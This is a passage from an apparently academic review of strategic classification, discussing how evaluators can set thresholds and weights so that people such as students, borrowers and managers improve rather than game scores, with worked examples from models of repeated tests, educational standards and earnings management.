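Ahmadi and colleagues study an evaluator who wants to accept as many qualified agents as possible, including those who become qualified, while accepting few or no unqualified ones. These two aims can conflict. Raising some of the measured quantities reflects real improvement, while others can only be gamed. When each further point of a quantity takes the same effort as the last, an agent who responds to a weighted score raises only the quantity with the most weight per unit of effort. Shrivastava and colleagues model agents' behaviour the same way.

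Suppose borrowers are creditworthy if their repayment record and account history add up to at least 10. Raising the repayment record by a point costs 2 and makes a borrower more reliable. Renting a place on a stranger's account adds a point of account history for 1, but leaves the borrower no more reliable. A loan is worth 6. As with a single score, if the threshold is 10, borrowers who start with a total of 4 or more can rent enough account history to get the loan without spending more than it is worth.

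The bank can raise the threshold to 16. Only borrowers who really had 10 or more can reach it, so the bank makes no mistakes. But nobody improves, and creditworthy borrowers below 16 have to manipulate to get a loan they deserve.

The bank could instead count the repayment record double, so that the same effort raises the score equally through improvement or manipulation. Ahmadi and colleagues assume that agents improve when the two are equal. Suppose the threshold on this new score is 15. Ana has a repayment record of 2 and an account history of 6. She raises her record by 2.5 and gets the loan, and her total of 10.5 makes her creditworthy. Ben has a record of 5 and a history of 1. He raises his record by 2 and also gets the loan, but his total is only 8, so he is still not creditworthy. Ben's score was higher than Ana's to begin with, so no threshold on this score admits her and keeps him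 out. Some errors arise because the weights that encourage improvement differ from those that best describe who is creditworthy.

Ahmadi and colleagues show that when the bank scores two quantities, only one of which borrowers can improve, it need only compare two kinds of weighted score. One keeps the original weights and raises the threshold, and the other sets the weights so that improvement is just as worthwhile as manipulation. Which is better depends on how many borrowers resemble Ana and how many resemble Ben.

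They also consider an evaluator who chooses which criteria to offer from a list, where meeting any one is enough, as when a school offers different routes to a diploma. Each student takes the easiest route available. If the school insists on no unqualified graduates, a simple procedure finds the best set of routes. It starts with all of them, removes any route that some student would take by manipulation, lets the students choose again, and repeats until nobody manipulates.

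The repetition is necessary because removing a route can create new manipulation. Suppose one student would fake a portfolio, while another would learn a lot from making one. If the school drops the portfolio, the second student may cheat on an exam instead. The school then has to drop the exam too, and perhaps both students end up doing a demanding project that makes them qualified.

The problem becomes NP-hard if the school tolerates even a fixed number of unqualified graduates. Under zero tolerance, the school must remove every route that lets unqualified students graduate. Once it tolerates some, it must decide which of those routes to keep, and their benefits overlap. The problem is also NP-hard if the school can invent its own criteria instead of choosing from a list. It is manageable if the school uses one weighted score and wants to know whether some weighting would classify everyone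 correctly and lead every student who could become qualified to do so. These results matter most for evaluators with many possible criteria, since a school with six routes can check all 64 combinations.

### Knowing what causes what

All these methods require the evaluator to know which changes are improvements. The teacher has to know that studying produces understanding, and the bank has to know that a rented account does not make a borrower more reliable. Miller and colleagues prove that every method for designing good incentives requires such causal knowledge.

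Miller and colleagues suppose there is a method that, given data on a population and how hard each change is to make, always finds a rule that makes people better on average or correctly reports that none exists. In their hiring example, a software company is unsure whether open-source contributions make better engineers. It could use the method to look for a rule that raises skill when contributions are the only thing applicants can change. If the method finds one, contributions cause skill, and if it reports that none exists, they don't. Repeating this for every pair of directly linked quantities would reveal the direction of every link. Data from passive observation can't generally settle those directions, so the method must rely on causal knowledge from another source. Miller and colleagues stress that good incentives are still possible, since an evaluator can run experiments, for example.

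Miller and colleagues show that an evaluator need not score only things that cause the outcome. An exam mark is an effect of understanding rather than a cause of it, but a student will still study if that is the easiest way to raise the mark. Xie and colleagues object to labelling measured quantities as causal or non-causal at all, because a student can raise the same mark by studying or by cheating. This objection doesn't apply to Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, because they label the actions instead of the marks.

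Scoring only causes has advantages when the evaluator can't see everything that matters. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bank for which income affects repayment, while education is only correlated with it because both reflect family background. Suppose borrowers whose families can help them can repay from an income of 30,000, and others from 40,000, but the bank can't see who has help. If it requires 40,000 and ignores education, everyone it accepts will repay. Rejected borrowers who can raise their incomes to 40,000 become good borrowers by doing so. If the bank also counts education, some will take a course that has no effect on repayment. Góis and colleagues prove that a demanding rule based only on causes can eliminate errors, provided that the hidden factor matters only within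 a limited range and agents will go far enough to leave that range. In the example, a borrower with family help who can't raise her income above 35,000 would still be refused a loan she could have repaid.

Agents' responses can also reveal which features cause the outcome and which merely predict it. In an example from *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics*, a university finds that school grades and the make of car an applicant's parents drive both predict success. If it rewards grades, applicants study more and later do better at university. If it rewards expensive cars, families rent them for the visit day, and cars stop predicting success. A university that regularly re-estimates its formula will therefore shift weight from cars to grades.

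This works only if applicants really change the quantity in question. If they forged their grades, grades would predict success less well, even though learning more at school does help. The university also has to wait to see how its students turn out, and it never sees how the applicants it rejected would have done. One version of Ahmadi and colleagues' procedure for choosing criteria learns in a similar way, dropping a route whenever someone who took it proves unqualified. With 20 routes, about 2,400 students are enough to be 95% confident that, under the chosen set, at most 5% of students graduate unqualified and the share who graduate qualified is within five percentage points of the best possible.

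### When agents don't know the rule or the causes

The agent also needs causal knowledge to work out which effort will raise her score. In *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification*, Efthymiou, Podimata and colleagues (2025) study agents who are unsure either how much each quantity counts toward the score or how strongly one quantity affects another. Each agent looks for the least effort that she believes will get her over the threshold with a chosen probability, such as 90%.

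Uncertainty makes the agent favour effort with a predictable effect. Suppose she needs 10 points. One activity adds 2 points an hour for certain. Another adds either 1 or 4 points an hour, with equal probability, and the rate stays the same however long she continues. The uncertain activity is better on average, but she would need ten hours of it to be 90% sure of passing, compared with five hours of the predictable one. This works against an evaluator who wants her to choose the uncertain activity.

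Efthymiou and colleagues illustrate this with simulated patients who want a doctor to classify them as having a low risk of heart disease. The doctor cannot reliably observe drinking, diet, exercise and smoking, so she scores only diabetes, blood fats, blood pressure and obesity. But she would prefer patients to change their habits rather than treat the measured conditions directly. Treatment can also be a real improvement, since lowering cholesterol with drugs reduces the risk, so the doctor prefers one kind of improvement over another.

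The simulation takes its causal links from a survey of medical experts. If the doctor scores only blood pressure, a unit of effort on treating it directly improves the score by 1, while a unit on changing smoking habits improves it by 0.86, diet by 0.84, exercise by 0.82 and drinking by 0.62. Each further unit of effort is harder than the last, so patients spread their effort in proportion to these numbers, and most of it goes into habits that the doctor doesn't score. As patients become less sure how the doctor weights the four conditions, they shift towards direct treatment, because a change of diet affects several conditions at once and its effect on the score is harder to predict.

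The patients were simulated, and the simulation assumes that every habit or condition is equally hard to change. Giving up smoking is much harder for most people than taking a tablet, and with realistic differences in difficulty the patients might choose treatment even if they knew the rule perfectly.

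## How do repeated tests with promotion and relegation change the choice?

A student who will be tested again next term has an extra reason to learn, because part of what she learns carries over, while faked marks have to be faked again. Huang and colleagues use the ladder of levels described earlier to work out when this reason outweighs the fact that manipulation is easier.

### The model

As before, an agent with attribute $x$ chooses $a^+$ points of improvement and $a^-$ points of manipulation, and her score decides whether she moves up a level, moves down or stays. Each point of improvement costs her $c^+$, and each point of manipulation costs a lower amount, $c^-$. After each test she receives the reward for the level she has reached, which is zero at the bottom level and rises by $r$ with each level above it.

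Two things happen to her attribute before the next test. Skills fade without practice, so she keeps only a share $\gamma$ of it, the *retention factor*. She also gains $\delta$ points for every level she stands above the bottom. This is the *leg-up effect*, which represents the better teaching and other opportunities that often come with a higher level. If $l'$ is the level she has just reached, her attribute at the start of the next round is

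$$x' = \gamma\,(x + a^+) + \delta\,(l' - 1).$$

Suppose the retention factor is 0.8 and the leg-up is half a point per level. A student who finishes the term with an attribute of 5 and moves into the third class starts the next term at $0.8 \times 5 + 0.5 \times 2 = 5$, so the leg-up exactly makes up for what she forgets. In the first class, she would start at 4. The leg-up depends on the class she reaches, so a student who cheats her way into the third class gets the same extra point.

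The agent looks ahead indefinitely but gives less weight to later rounds. A unit of payoff next round is worth $\beta$ units to her now, where $\beta$ is the *discount factor*, and a unit in the round after that is worth $\beta^2$. Numbering the rounds $t = 0, 1, 2, \dots$, she chooses her efforts to maximise

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\beta^t\left[\,r\,(l_{t+1}-1) - c^+a_t^+ - c^-a_t^-\,\right].$$

### The effective cost of improvement

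Suppose the agent expects to do some improvement next round anyway. If she does an extra point of it now, a share $\gamma$ survives, so next round she can do $\gamma$ points less. That saves her $\gamma c^+$ next round, which is worth $\beta\gamma c^+$ to her now. The effective cost of the point is therefore

$$c^+ - \beta\gamma c^+ = (1-\beta\gamma)\,c^+.$$

Huang and colleagues prove that if this exceeds $c^-$, the agent never improves, wherever the evaluator puts the thresholds.

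The same condition follows from comparing improvement with manipulation in every round. One point of real improvement replaces one faked point now, $\gamma$ faked points next round, $\gamma^2$ the round after, and so on. The total discounted saving is $c^-(1 + \beta\gamma + \beta^2\gamma^2 + \dots) = c^-/(1-\beta\gamma)$. Improvement can be worthwhile only if a point of it costs no more than this.

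When $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both 0.8, $1-\beta\gamma$ is 0.36. If improvement costs 0.8 and manipulation 0.7, the effective cost of improvement is 0.288, well below 0.7. Huang and colleagues give language learning as an example, since anyone can study but fluency is hard to fake. If improvement costs 1.5 and manipulation 0.4, the effective cost of improvement is 0.54, and the agent will never improve. In a single round, the agent would manipulate in both cases. Repetition makes improvement possible as long as it costs less than about 2.8 times as much as manipulation.

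If the agent forgets everything between tests, or doesn't care about later rounds, $\beta\gamma$ is zero and the condition is the same as in a single round. More frequent tests raise $\beta\gamma$. If the evaluator halves the time between tests, the agent retains about 89% of her attribute from one test to the next, and her discount factor per test also rises to about 0.89. The effective cost of improving in the second example falls from 0.54 to 0.30, below the 0.4 that manipulation costs. This assumes that a faked point still costs as much at each test, which would not hold for a student who can reuse stolen answers.

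The condition is necessary for improvement but not sufficient. Suppose a point of improvement costs 0.8 and a point of manipulation costs 0.7. Improving by one point saves the agent only 0.7 in manipulation costs this round, which is less than the improvement costs. It saves another 0.56 next round, worth about 0.45 now, and that makes it worthwhile. The agent therefore has to want to pass at least twice. If she plans to give up after this round, she manipulates, as she would with a single test.

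Relegation matters for the same reason. If a student could never be relegated from the top class, she would need to pass the last test only once, and in this model she would gain nothing from what she retained afterwards. A diploma is permanent in this way, while a licence that professionals must renew by examination is closer to the model.

### How the response depends on the threshold

Huang and colleagues solve the case of two levels exactly. This case has one threshold, and the agent gets the reward in every round she reaches it. They suggest that it also describes an agent on a longer ladder who plans only one step ahead. The examples below use a reward of 1, costs of 0.8 and 0.7, and factors of 0.8, at first without a leg-up.

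Suppose the threshold is 5 and a student starts at 4. If she improves by a point, she finishes the round at 5 and forgets a fifth of that, so she starts the next round at 4 again. If she fakes the point instead, she starts the next round at 3.2, further below the threshold.

| Round | Starting attribute if she always improves | Net gain | Starting attribute if she always manipulates | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
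| 1 | 4 | 0.20 | 4 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.20 | 3.2 | −0.26 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.20 | 2.56 | −0.71 |

She does best by improving from the start. That gains her 0.2 in every round, which is worth 1 in today's terms. Manipulating once and then giving up is worth 0.3. Manipulating once and then starting to improve is worth about 0.59, because she has to make up 1.8 points in the second round.

A student who starts at 3 also improves. Gaining two points costs her 1.6, more than the first round's reward of 1, but the later rounds are worth 0.8 to her now, so she gains 0.2 overall. Improving is worthwhile only from a starting point of 2.75 or higher, and students below that do nothing. In a single round, a reward of 1 would justify faking up to 1.43 points, so only students above 3.57 would pass, all of them by manipulating. In this case, repetition changes how students pass and leads more of them to try.

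At thresholds up to about 3.5, even a student who starts from nothing improves. As the threshold rises, fewer students find improvement worthwhile, because each round they forget a fifth of a larger amount and have more to make up. At a threshold of 6, the effort of keeping up offsets 0.96 of the reward each round, leaving only 0.04. At 6.03, improvement is worthwhile only for students within 1.43 points of the threshold, which is also the largest gap worth closing by faking in a single round.

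When the threshold is above 6.03, some students can gain by manipulating once but not by improving. In this mixed regime, at a threshold of 6.5, students above 5.78 improve, those between 5.07 and 5.78 manipulate, and those below 5.07 do nothing.

Nobody improves when the threshold is above 7.14. A student who meets such a threshold forgets more than 1.43 points before the next test, so even manipulation will no longer be worthwhile by then. Anything she learns is therefore useful only once, so she manipulates if she is within 1.43 points of the threshold and otherwise does nothing. All these boundaries are proportional to the reward.

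The leg-up effect creates a further regime when the threshold is low. Suppose the upper level adds half a point each round. A student who stays there without making any effort drifts towards an attribute of 2.5, where the half-point she gains equals the fifth of her attribute that she forgets. If the threshold is only 2, the upper level will keep her above it. A student at 1.9 fakes a tenth of a point, starts the next round at 2.02, and never has to make an effort again. A student at 1 improves to 1.875 and fakes the last 0.125 points, because 1.875 is just enough for the leg-up to bring her to 2 by the next test. Learning the rest would cost slightly more and gain her nothing. Huang and colleagues prove this for cases where the reward and the cost of manipulation are high enough, as they are here.

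Manipulation harms the evaluator less in this regime than in others. The student is below the standard when she passes, but passing leads her to meet it a round later. An evaluator who cares only about her eventual attribute might accept this, but one who needs her to be competent as soon as she passes could not.

At thresholds above 2.5, the other regimes reappear, each shifted up by 2.5 points.

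| Threshold without a leg-up | Threshold with a leg-up of 0.5 | What agents below the threshold do |
|---|---|---|
| none | below 2.5 | improve if far away, and fake the last stretch |
| below 6.03 | 2.5 to 8.53 | improve if close enough, otherwise nothing |
| 6.03 to 7.14 | 8.53 to 9.64 | improve if close, manipulate if further away, otherwise nothing |
| above 7.14 | above 9.64 | manipulate if close enough, otherwise nothing |

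The leg-up therefore lets the evaluator set a higher threshold without driving agents to manipulate, but it doesn't widen the range of thresholds at which agents only improve.

### Why agents near the threshold can prefer to improve

In Alhanouti and Naghizadeh's one-round model, agents just below the threshold manipulate. In the mixed regime, those agents improve, and agents further away manipulate.

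Suppose a student is at 6 and the threshold is 6.5. If she fakes half a point, she gains 0.65 this round and starts the next at 4.8, too far below the threshold to try again. If she learns half a point, she gains 0.60 and starts the next round at 5.2. From there she can fake 1.3 points for a further gain of 0.09, worth 0.07 to her now. Improving is therefore worth 0.67, slightly more than manipulating. She gives up after that, so in this case improving only delays her fall.

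A student at 5.5 needs a whole point, so improving costs her 0.10 more than manipulating, while the head start in the next round is still worth only 0.07. She therefore manipulates. The head start is the same for everyone who improves, because they all finish the round at exactly 6.5. But the extra cost of improving is 0.1 per point needed, so it is smallest for students closest to the threshold.

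In Alhanouti and Naghizadeh's model, by contrast, the extra cost of improving is the same however close the agent is to the threshold. The opposite results come partly from repetition and partly from how each model treats costs. At a threshold of 6.5, a fixed cost of 0.1 for starting to improve, such as a course enrolment fee, would make every student within reach of the threshold manipulate, even with repeated tests. The choice therefore depends a good deal on whether the real cost of improvement builds up point by point or comes mostly at the start.

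### Retention matters more than patience

The effective-cost condition depends only on the product of the retention and discount factors, so forgetting less and being more patient affect it in the same way. The threshold up to which agents only improve is much more sensitive to retention than to discounting. It doubles from 6.03 to 12.05 when the retention factor rises from 0.8 to 0.9, but reaches only 6.15 when the discount factor rises by the same amount.

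Even an agent who valued the future as much as the present would not keep improving to meet a threshold above 6.25, because in every round the effort of making up for what she forgets would outweigh the reward. Better retention reduces that effort, and as the retention factor approaches 1, the highest threshold she is willing to maintain rises without limit.

The same difference appears on longer ladders. Without a leg-up, Huang and colleagues prove, no set of thresholds can keep an agent who only improves at an attribute of

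$$\frac{r}{(1-\beta)(1-\gamma)^2c^+}$$

or more. With the numbers used above, this ceiling is about 156. A discount factor of 0.9 doubles it, and a retention factor of 0.9 quadruples it. These are upper bounds, so what an evaluator can achieve may be much lower.

Huang and colleagues also simulated agents facing thresholds chosen to suit the evaluator. Those who retained 90% of their attribute never manipulated over 20 rounds. Those who retained 70% but had a discount factor of 0.9 eventually put only about 15% of their effort into improvement. An evaluator who wants improvement should therefore first consider whether people keep what they learn, and could, for example, test skills that they use between tests.

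### Agents who don't plan ahead

A short-sighted agent always manipulates, because manipulation takes less effort in the current round. In their companion paper, Huang and colleagues ask whether always manipulating benefits the agent in the long run. They compare an agent who only manipulates with one who only improves. Both choose the effort that is best for the current round, and each test's outcome is partly random.

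If an agent never improves, her attribute eventually decays to zero. She then has to fake the entire score she needs, and she spends most of her time around the highest level at which that is still worthwhile. An agent who never manipulates builds on what she has kept from earlier rounds. She spends most of her time near the top if each threshold is only slightly higher than the last, so that the next one is always close enough for improvement to be worth the effort.

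In simulations of 10,000 rounds with a retention factor of 0.9, the honest agent's payoff advantage grew as the evaluator divided the same range into more levels. But improvement cost only about 7% more than manipulation in these simulations (0.80 against 0.75 per point). The guarantee that the honest agent's payoff is at least as high as the manipulating agent's fails when manipulation costs far less than improvement or the reward per level is very large. In further simulations, larger rewards took both agents to higher levels but narrowed the gap between their payoffs.

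This comparison shows that agents can benefit from honest improvement, but not that they will choose it. A short-sighted agent does not see the long-run advantage, and a farsighted one can mix improvement with manipulation. Huang and colleagues used a learning algorithm to look for the best plan when the agent can do either or both. The plan it found could involve more improvement than manipulation even when improvement was harder, especially when the steps between thresholds were small. They leave open how a fully farsighted agent behaves in general when test results are random.

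They also simulated agents who improve in some rounds and manipulate in others, at random. Agents who improved at least 40% of the time were mostly at the top level. But when agents improved less than about 10% of the time, the evaluator's decisions were less accurate than when they never improved, because a little real ability let them reach more levels by cheating. Similarly, the student at 6 in the earlier example learned half a point in one round, which made cheating worthwhile in the next.

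### Other models in which improvement lasts

*Stateful Strategic Regression* (Harris, Heidari and Wu, 2021) extends Kleinberg and Raghavan's classroom example to several rounds. The student has a fixed amount of time in each round and wants to maximize the sum of her grades. There is no threshold, she forgets nothing, and grades in later rounds count as much as grades in earlier ones.

In the earlier classroom example, no weighting could get the student to study. With equal weights, an hour of cheating or copying adds 2.5 to her overall grade, while an hour of studying adds 2. If what she learns adds another 2 in every later round, an hour of studying is worth 4 with one more round to follow, so she studies in every round except the last. If only a tenth of the benefit carries over, she studies when at least three more rounds will follow.

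Harris and colleagues show that if studying accumulates faster than cheating, enough rounds will always make studying the better choice. In the promotion-relegation model, more rounds alone can't guarantee this. With retention and discount factors of 0.8, one point of improvement replaces at most about 2.8 points of manipulation in present value, however many tests follow, because the improvement fades and the agent gives less weight to later tests.

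In Harris and colleagues' model, the student cheats in the last round because no later grade depends on what she learns. Huang and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the tests never end. That is reasonable for a hospital or a restaurant, but a pupil eventually sits her final exams. The promotion-relegation model therefore probably predicts too little cheating on the tests just before she leaves, which are often the ones that matter most to her.

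Improvement can also take time to have an effect. *Algorithmic Decision-Making under Agents with Persistent Improvement* (Xie, Tan and Zhang, 2024) models an agent who makes one effort at the start. Her attribute then rises gradually, and she gets a single reward once it crosses the threshold. The attribute is the similarity $x$ between her mix of skills and the ideal one, with 1 as a perfect match. An effort $k$ between 0 and 1 shrinks her distance from the ideal, measured by $1/x^2 - 1$, by a factor of $(1+k)^2$ each round, so more effort gets her accepted sooner. Her payoff is the reward of 1, discounted for the wait, minus $k$.

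If the threshold is 0.9, a student starts at 0.8, and a reward loses about 9% of its value each round, her best effort is about 0.18. She is then accepted after 2.6 rounds, with a net gain of about 0.60. Patience makes a large difference in this model because the effort comes first and the only reward comes at the end. Anyone who starts above 0.07 chooses to improve when the reward loses about 9% of its value each round, but only those who start above 0.53 do when it loses 23%. In the promotion-relegation model, a comparable change in patience barely changed the threshold that agents would improve to meet, since passing brings a reward in the same round.

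Xie and colleagues then let agents manipulate instead of improving, but an agent who is caught is never accepted. A sudden jump would reveal the manipulation, so the agent imitates the progress of someone making the greatest possible effort. If manipulating lowers an agent's utility by her distance from the threshold, the student at 0.8 manipulates unless the chance of detection exceeds about 26%. A student at 0.89 switches to improvement at about 13%, because she needs little effort to qualify and would lose the whole reward if caught. For high thresholds, they prove that the agents closest to the threshold manipulate when detection is impossible. When the risk of detection is small, the closest agents improve and only a group further away manipulates, and above a certain risk nobody manipulates.

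They also model forgetting, but differently from Huang and colleagues. An agent who makes too little effort drifts back towards her original mix of skills and settles between it and the ideal. Her best effort is never more than 0.35, so she may never reach a demanding threshold. In the promotion-relegation model, an agent can get as far as she is willing to work for, but she has to keep working to stay there.

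### How far the results depend on the assumptions

The model assumes that the evaluator knows how much agents forget, how patient they are and how burdensome they find each kind of effort. A mistake about retention can lead the evaluator to set a threshold that produces no improvement. In the two-level example, an evaluator who thinks agents retain 88% when they really retain 80% will believe that they improve to meet any threshold up to about 10. If the evaluator then sets a threshold of 9, agents will only manipulate or do nothing.

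Huang and colleagues find the same pattern in simulations with up to eight levels. Overestimating retention by 10% reduced the evaluator's payoff by 82% and led all agents to manipulate by the end, whereas underestimating it by 10% reduced the payoff by 0.4%. Overestimating patience by 10% reduced the payoff by 33%. A 30% underestimate of the effort needed to improve reduced it by 15% and led almost everyone to manipulate. An evaluator that is unsure should therefore assume that agents forget more, care less about the future and find improvement harder than it estimates.

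Errors of up to 30% about the leg-up effect made no difference, but the true leg-up in these simulations was only 0.01 points per level. A 30% error in such a small number changes almost nothing, so the result is weak evidence that evaluators can safely misjudge a large leg-up.

Agents also have to know these quantities and plan many rounds ahead. Most participants in the Prolific experiment failed to find the best plan for a single application when its parts counted unequally. The advantage of improving is harder to see than that plan, because manipulation is better in the current round and its disadvantages appear only later.

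The model has a single attribute, which leaves out much of what makes real test preparation ambiguous. If that attribute is algebra, moving teaching hours from geometry to algebra counts as pure improvement, even if students get worse at geometry. Agents will also favour skills that last. Suppose grammar and vocabulary take the same effort to learn and add the same to the score, but students retain 90% of their grammar and 60% of their vocabulary from one test to the next. With a discount factor of 0.8, the effective effort per point is 28% of the initial effort for grammar and 52% for vocabulary, so students will concentrate on grammar whatever the evaluator would prefer.

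Huang and colleagues extend their central condition to other patterns of learning. They replace the retention factor with the largest amount that an extra point of an attribute in one round can add to that attribute in the next. This number can exceed 1 if learning builds on itself. At 1.1, with a discount factor of 0.8, the effective cost of improvement is only 12% of its full cost, so improvement could be possible even if it cost eight times as much as manipulation. They expect a similar condition to hold for several attributes that affect one another. Like the original, it would identify cases where improvement is impossible, but it would not predict which attributes agents will work on.

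Another assumption is that faked points vanish after each test. Points from copied answers do, but a forged qualification can stay on a CV for years. If faked points lasted as long as real ones, repetition would reduce the effective effort of manipulation as much as that of improvement, and agents would choose whichever took less effort, as in a single round. Harris and colleagues' result has the same limitation, since it requires the effects of studying to accumulate faster than those of cheating. Repeated tests therefore favour improvement only if the evaluator checks afresh each time instead of relying on earlier passes.

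Manipulation is never detected in the promotion-relegation model either. If the penalty grows with every faked point, the evaluator can treat it as part of the cost of manipulation, and the results still apply. A fixed chance of exposure works differently because it makes faking a tenth of a point as risky as faking two points. As in Xie and colleagues' model, this deters agents near the threshold most. With repeated tests, an agent caught faking may also lose the rewards of many later rounds, so even a small chance of detection could outweigh the lower cost of manipulation. The model therefore probably underestimates improvement where evaluators do catch people.

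## When does an agent accept a low level instead of trying to rise?

In the single-test examples, agents who started too far below the threshold did nothing, because reaching it would have taken more effort than it was worth. An agent may also give up a level she has already reached because keeping it takes too much effort. Or she may accept a bad result now because it makes a good one easier to get later.

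### A threshold that is too high from the start

*A Simple Model of Educational Standards* (Costrell, 1994) models a high-school diploma. Employers see only whether a student has one. Students care about free time and future earnings, and they can't cheat. A graduate earns a wage equal to the standard for the diploma, because employers know that graduates do just enough to meet it. A non-graduate earns the wage of someone who made no effort at school.

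Each student has a highest standard she is willing to meet, at which the higher wage just makes up for the lost free time. She works exactly hard enough to graduate if the actual standard is below this level, and does nothing if it is above, because employers would never see a partial effort. As the standard rises, her effort therefore rises with it and then drops abruptly to zero. Costrell notes that the drop remains even when luck affects who passes.

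Suppose non-graduates earn 10, and the highest standards that 100 students are willing to meet range evenly from 10 to 30.

| Standard | Graduates | Earnings of each graduate | Non-graduates, earning 10 each | Total earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 70 | 16 | 30 | 1,420 |
| 20 | 50 | 20 | 50 | 1,500 |
| 24 | 30 | 24 | 70 | 1,420 |

Raising the standard from 16 to 20 leads 50 students to work harder and earn 4 more each. Another 20 students, who were doing enough work to earn 16, stop working and lose 6 each. A further rise to 24 increases earnings by 4 each for 30 students and reduces them by 10 each for 20 students. A policymaker who wants the highest total earnings would choose 20. Costrell proves that a policymaker who gives extra weight to low earners would choose a lower standard, because the losses fall on students who end up with the least.

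Students give up completely in this model because the diploma is all or nothing. If employers could see exactly how much each student had learned, a student unwilling to reach a standard of 20 might still work to reach 15. Costrell finds that giving employers this information would raise average achievement if students differ as much as they plausibly do. If students were nearly identical, it would lower average achievement, because a well-chosen standard can push almost all of them to work harder than they would like.

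The model also assumes that all non-graduates are equally productive, so nobody's wage depends on who else fails. *The Impact of Educational Standards on the Level and Distribution of Earnings* (1998) lets workers' ability vary and reaches a different conclusion, that a higher standard can raise the earnings of both the most and the least able. Some fairly able people join the non-graduates, and employers who can't tell non-graduates apart then think better of the whole group. People who would have passed the old standard but fail the new one lose.

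Evidence on whether real students give up in this way is mixed. Costrell cites Jonathan Jacobson's 1992 study of US states that introduced minimum-competency tests for graduation. The weakest fifth of students improved, while the middle three fifths got worse. If discouragement had been the main effect, the weakest students should have suffered most. But a minimum-competency test sets a low standard by design, so the study is weak evidence of how they would respond to a demanding one. Costrell adds that the losses were concentrated among college-bound students, whom the model leaves out.

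### A level that is too costly to keep

In the promotion-relegation model, an agent who has reached a level must keep making up for what she forgets. Huang and colleagues show that above a certain threshold, every agent ends up at the lower of two levels with an attribute of zero, including those who improved at first. An agent who has just met such a threshold forgets so much before the next test that she starts it outside the range where improving is worthwhile.

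With the numbers used earlier for two levels and no leg-up, this collapse begins at a threshold of about 6.06, so any improvement is temporary at almost every threshold in the mixed regime.

A student who starts with an attribute of 10, well above either of two possible thresholds, makes no effort until she forgets enough to fall below the threshold.

| Round | Starting attribute, threshold 6 | Effort | Starting attribute, threshold 6.5 | Effort |
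|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | none | 10 | none |
| 2 | 8 | none | 8 | none |
| 3 | 6.4 | none | 6.4 | learns 0.1 |
| 4 | 5.12 | learns 0.88 | 5.2 | fakes 1.3 |
| 5 | 4.8 | learns 1.2 | 4.16 | gives up |
| Later | 4.8 | learns 1.2 every round | falls towards 0 | none |

At a threshold of 6, she stays at the upper level permanently, bringing her attribute back to 6 every round. At 6.5, relearning what she forgets would cost 1.04 a round, slightly more than the reward of 1, so she fakes one last pass and then gives up the upper level, and her attribute disappears.

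The complete collapse depends on the assumption that an agent who stops learning loses the same share of her attribute every round. People usually keep some of what they have learned, so she would probably settle at a low level of skill rather than none. She would still have a reason to give up, because that depends on how much she has to relearn to stay at the higher level.

When there are more levels, an agent can also get stuck partway up. In one simulation by Huang and colleagues, each point of improvement reduced the agent's payoff by 1.5 and each point of manipulation by 0.4, so the agent never had a reason to improve. It started at the bottom of eight levels with an attribute of zero, reached level 5 and stayed there indefinitely. Each further level would have added 0.63 to its reward, enough to offset about 1.6 more faked points, which it would have had to fake again at every test.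 The leg-up didn't help either, because at level 5 it could sustain an attribute of only 0.2, while the top threshold was 7.98.

The evaluator in this simulation chose both the thresholds and the reward for its own benefit. It could not make improvement worthwhile, so it settled for a low-reward scheme in which the agent stalled. Its payoff was about 108, compared with about 630 in simulations where agents improved all the way to the top.

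A second simulated agent gave up a level repeatedly and still ended at the top. There were five levels, with thresholds of 4, 8, 12 and 16 for the upper four. Improvement cost 1 a point and manipulation 0.365, each level above the bottom added 1 to the reward, and the leg-up was large, at 0.8 points per level. Applying the model's rules to the path that Huang and colleagues describe gives these steps, with periods counted from zero:

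| Period | Level before the test | Attribute before the test | Action | Level after the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | fakes 4 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.8 | fakes 7.2 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 2.2 | fakes 9.8 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 4.2 | fakes 11.8 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 6.6 | nothing | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 7.6 | fakes 8.4 | 5 |
| 6 | 5 | 9.3 | nothing | 4 |
| 7 | 4 | 9.9 | fakes 6.1 | 5 |
| 8 | 5 | 11.1 | nothing | 4 |
| 9 | 4 | 11.3 | improves by 4.7 | 5 |

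In period 4, the agent lets itself drop from level 5 to level 4 because a test can move it down by only one level. To stay at level 5, it would have to fake 9.4 points at a cost of about 3.5. If it does nothing, it loses only 1 in reward and 0.8 points of leg-up. Doing nothing again at level 4 would drop it to level 3, so it fakes points to move back up.

Meanwhile, the leg-up keeps adding to the agent's attribute, and by period 9 the gap to the top threshold has shrunk to 4.7 points. The effort of learning those points outweighs that round's reward of 4, but the agent never has to make an effort again. At an attribute of 16, it forgets 3.2 points a round, and the leg-up from the top level restores exactly 3.2. An observer who saw only the levels might conclude that the agent's ability was unstable, although its attribute rose before every test.

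This path requires a strong leg-up and a precise balance of costs. The effective cost of improvement was 0.36, just below the manipulation cost of 0.365. Huang and colleagues also found that simulated agents who retained only 40% or 50% of their attribute between tests alternated repeatedly between pure improvement and pure manipulation, because they kept losing their qualifications and having to regain them.

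### A bad result now for a better one later

In the cases so far, an agent who gave up stopped making an effort. If she can move part of her score from one period to the next, she may do better by making a bad result worse. Jensen's managers did this when they announced a record loss after missing their target.

*The Effect of Bonus Schemes on Accounting Decisions* (Healy, 1984) describes when managers benefit from accepting a low level of earnings. A typical plan gave managers a share of the earnings above a threshold and nothing below it. Standard Oil of California, for instance, set aside 2% of the amount by which its income exceeded 6% of its capital. Some plans also capped the bonus. Managers had some control over *accruals*, the accounting adjustments that separate reported earnings from cash flow. They could use accruals to move earnings between years, but whatever they added in one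 year they had to subtract in another.

Suppose a manager gets a bonus if earnings reach 100, and she can move up to 10 of earnings between this year and next. If this year's earnings are 85 before any adjustment, she can report at most 95. She will miss the bonus whatever she reports, so she reports 75 and saves 10 for next year. Accountants call this "taking a bath". This manipulates the score in both years, lowering it in the first and raising it in the second, without changing the company's real performance.

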